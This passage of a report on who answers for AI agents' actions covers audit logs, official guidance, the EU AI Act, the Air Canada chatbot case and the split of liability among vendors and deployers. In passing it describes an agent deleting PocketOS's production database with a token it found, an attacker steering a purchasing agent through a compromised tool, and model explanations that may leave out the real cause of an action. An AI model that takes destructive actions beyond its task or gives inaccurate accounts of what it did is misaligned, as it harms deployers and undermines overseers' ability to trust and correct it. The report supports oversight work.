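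*p* × 50,000 > (1 − *p*) × 500

which is true for any *p* above about 1 per cent. An engineer who follows this rule could raise many false alarms for each real one. If her manager criticises her for them, she will start to wait for certainty, and the company will lose the benefit of having given her the right.

### A record that connects an action to people

After a harmful action, investigators need to find out who gave the agent its authority, what somebody approved, which agent acted and what changed. For the deletion of the volume prod-007, the record could look like this:

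```
task:       7731
delegated:  head of infrastructure, mandate 12, valid until 31 December
requested:  delete prod-007 (agent's stated reason: unused for 90 days)
approved:   data engineer at 10:22 and second engineer at 10:31,
            "delete prod-007 after 48 hours"
acted:      storage-agent, version 5.2, with model version and settings
changed:    prod-007 disconnected Tuesday 10:32, deleted Thursday 10:32
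undo:       backup from Tuesday 09:00, kept until 30 November
```

The real record would identify each person by name. The agent's version matters because a company may change the model or instructions several times a month, and investigators can't test the version that made a mistake if they don't know which one it was. The record also keeps the agent's stated reason separate from the text the engineers approved. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that industry groups asked NIST for a similar distinction, with records that separate human intent from what the agent carried out.

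The task number connects entries from different systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from May 2026, describes several agents that together approve payments or update records. Each agent's log covers only part of the task, so when something goes wrong, nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The guidance recommends keeping a unified log of exchanges between agents, denying agents write access to logs, and requiring a person's approval before any log entries are deleted.

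When an agent shares a person's password or account, even a careful log names only that person and can't show which of them acted. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny having done something. An employee could truthfully deny making a transfer logged under her name, or falsely blame the agent for one she made herself.

### What a log cannot prove

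A log can prove that an approval arrived at 10:22, but not that the engineer read or understood the request. NIST adds that reflexive approvals stop being good evidence of what people wanted.

A familiar name in the log doesn't prove who was in control either. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Every entry carries the agent's usual identity, so the log looks legitimate and the company takes longer to notice.

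Investigators also can't be sure from a log why a model acted. Australian Government guidance suggests recording the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This can help investigators find a misread name or a planted instruction. But the written reasoning may omit what actually led to the action, and so may an explanation the model gives afterwards, like the one from PocketOS's agent.

Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. A tool may do part of its work outside the company's monitoring, and a command sent with a stray token may appear only in the host's log. Comparing the agent's log with the records of the host or payment processor can reveal these gaps. The company also needs evidence from drills, because even a complete log doesn't prove that somebody could have prevented the harm.

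### What official guidance asks for

Governments broadly agree that a human should answer for what an agent does, but most of their guidance is voluntary. The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies and to clearly assign responsibility for errors. It recommends human control before, during and after a task, including a way to reverse the result. Its disclaimer says the material is general and isn't legal advice.

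Australia has written stricter rules for its own government. An addendum to its technical standard for AI requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems, and to keep people able to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. The suggested measures include a process for people to intervene in irreversible actions, and accountability for outcomes even when an agent made the decisions over many steps without a person.

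That last measure could create a moral crumple zone if an agency named an official and did nothing else. The requirement for human intervention reduces the danger, but the addendum doesn't require an agency to check that the official could act in time.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. One of its four parts, on making people "meaningfully accountable", recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and a clear division of responsibilities within the organisation and with its suppliers. It also warns about automation bias, which suggests that having a person in the process may not be enough.

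NIST is at an earlier stage. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The proposed project would first cover agents inside companies, not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not initially help a shop decide how to treat a customer's own agent that asks to recover an account.

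NIST has made some progress since then. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts that began in August. But the NCCoE page still describes a "potential" project, with a draft project description to come.

| Document | Main request about people | Status |
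|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Assign responsibility for errors, and require human approval for high-impact actions | Voluntary |
| NIST concept paper, February 2026 | Comment on how to connect agents' actions to human authorisation | A request for comments |
| Australian addendum | Assign human accountability and keep people able to intervene | Says "must" to government agencies, but doesn't bind private companies |
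| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Make people meaningfully accountable | Voluntary |

None of these documents requires a company to name the person who restores a system, or a deputy. A company could follow them all and still have nobody to call when an agent deletes a database at night.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main rules on human oversight don't apply yet and will probably cover few of the agents that reset passwords or manage servers. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring or the safety of critical infrastructure.

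Article 14 requires a provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. When the system is in use, deployers must give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. In the summary by VDE, a German engineering association, the provider builds the technical means of oversight and the deployer assigns people to use them.

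Together, the two articles come close to the conditions for fair accountability. Authority corresponds to the right to act, monitoring provides information, and the stop button is a control. But neither article sets a time limit for a stop to work, so a company still needs its own timing test. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

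These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that took effect on 27 July and is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the postponement.

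The EU did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but narrowed the reach of the rules. A system used solely for convenience, automation or better performance, with no safety role, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that organizes a water company's office files would probably fall outside the rules, while one whose mistake could disable the water treatment controls might fall within them. For some regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where other EU law gives equal or better protection.

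The rules will apply to high-risk systems put into service before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how the test for design changes will work for agents, which may receive a new model every few months. Replacing the model could be routine maintenance or a significant change, depending on what the new one can do.

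A company also can't escape the rules by giving its system a harmless name. IAPP notes that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis, because the classification depends on the system's purpose and how the company uses it. An agent that answers employees' general questions is different from one that ranks job applicants, even if both run on the same model.

Providers and deployers must already take steps to support "AI literacy" among the staff who operate their systems, even if their agents aren't high-risk. The amending law weakened this duty, and companies don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. For an approver, useful training would include practice with realistic requests, some of them harmful.

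### Can a company blame its agent?

A Canadian decision from February 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, suggests not. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The policy on another page of the airline's website didn't allow passengers to apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

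Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also found that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

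The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave wrong information and didn't change an account or delete anything. Still, the reasoning seems even stronger for a privileged action, because the company must have given the agent the access it used. California has since adopted a similar principle by statute. From January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

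Neither rule determines how the companies behind an agent should divide the cost among themselves.

### Dividing responsibility among companies

At least four companies had some control over what happened at PocketOS:

| Party | Company | What it controlled | What it could reasonably answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Anthropic | The model's training and testing | Known dangerous behaviour that it didn't disclose or try to reduce |
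| Tool vendor | Cursor | The agent's software and approval prompts | Safeguards that don't work as described |
| Host | Railway | Token scopes, deletion delays and off-site backups | Unsafe defaults and unclear warnings |
| Deployer | PocketOS | The agent's task, the credentials within its reach and its own backups | Unnecessary access and missing backups |

The best case for making the deployer bear most of the loss is that only the deployer sees the whole arrangement. Anthropic couldn't know that a domain token was in a PocketOS file, and Railway couldn't know that an agent might read it. The deployer also decides whether the time an agent saves is worth the risk, and it knows which data its business can't survive without. If vendors paid for every loss, some customers would stop keeping backups, and vendors would charge careful customers more. Consumers also benefit from a clear rule.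 A driver whose car rental booking disappears can complain to the rental firm without finding out which company trained the model.

There is a strong case for vendors sharing the loss when their defaults are unsafe, because one change by a vendor can protect all its customers. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose a host with 50,000 customers could add a deletion delay to its API for £250,000. If each customer instead spent £400 on its own protection, the total would be £20 million.

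Railway's case fits this argument. Within about a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the dashboard's deletion delay to the API, which no customer could have done. Customers who knew only the dashboard also could not easily have discovered that API deletions had no such delay.

The same reasoning makes the deployer responsible for other precautions. An engineer can remove a stray token from a file in a few minutes, and the host can't do it for her. A fair division would therefore make the deployer answer to its own customers first. The deployer could then recover part of the cost from the vendor if it couldn't reasonably have discovered or changed the vendor's unsafe default. The vendor should pay less if it gave a clear warning and offered a safer setting that the deployer ignored.

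EU law supports this only in part. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. This duty doesn't cover most free and open-source components, and it doesn't determine who pays. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for defects without proof of negligence, but only by individuals, and not for the loss of data used for professional purposes. A company in PocketOS's position couldn't use it to recover the value of its database.

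Such a company mostly has to rely on its contracts, which may leave it with little. If a host limits its liability to a year's fees, a customer paying £20 a month can recover at most £240 of a £100,000 loss. A small customer probably can't negotiate a higher limit. It may have more success asking the host for an emergency number for someone who can freeze or restore data, a promise to keep the relevant logs after an incident, and advance notice of changes to how deletion works.
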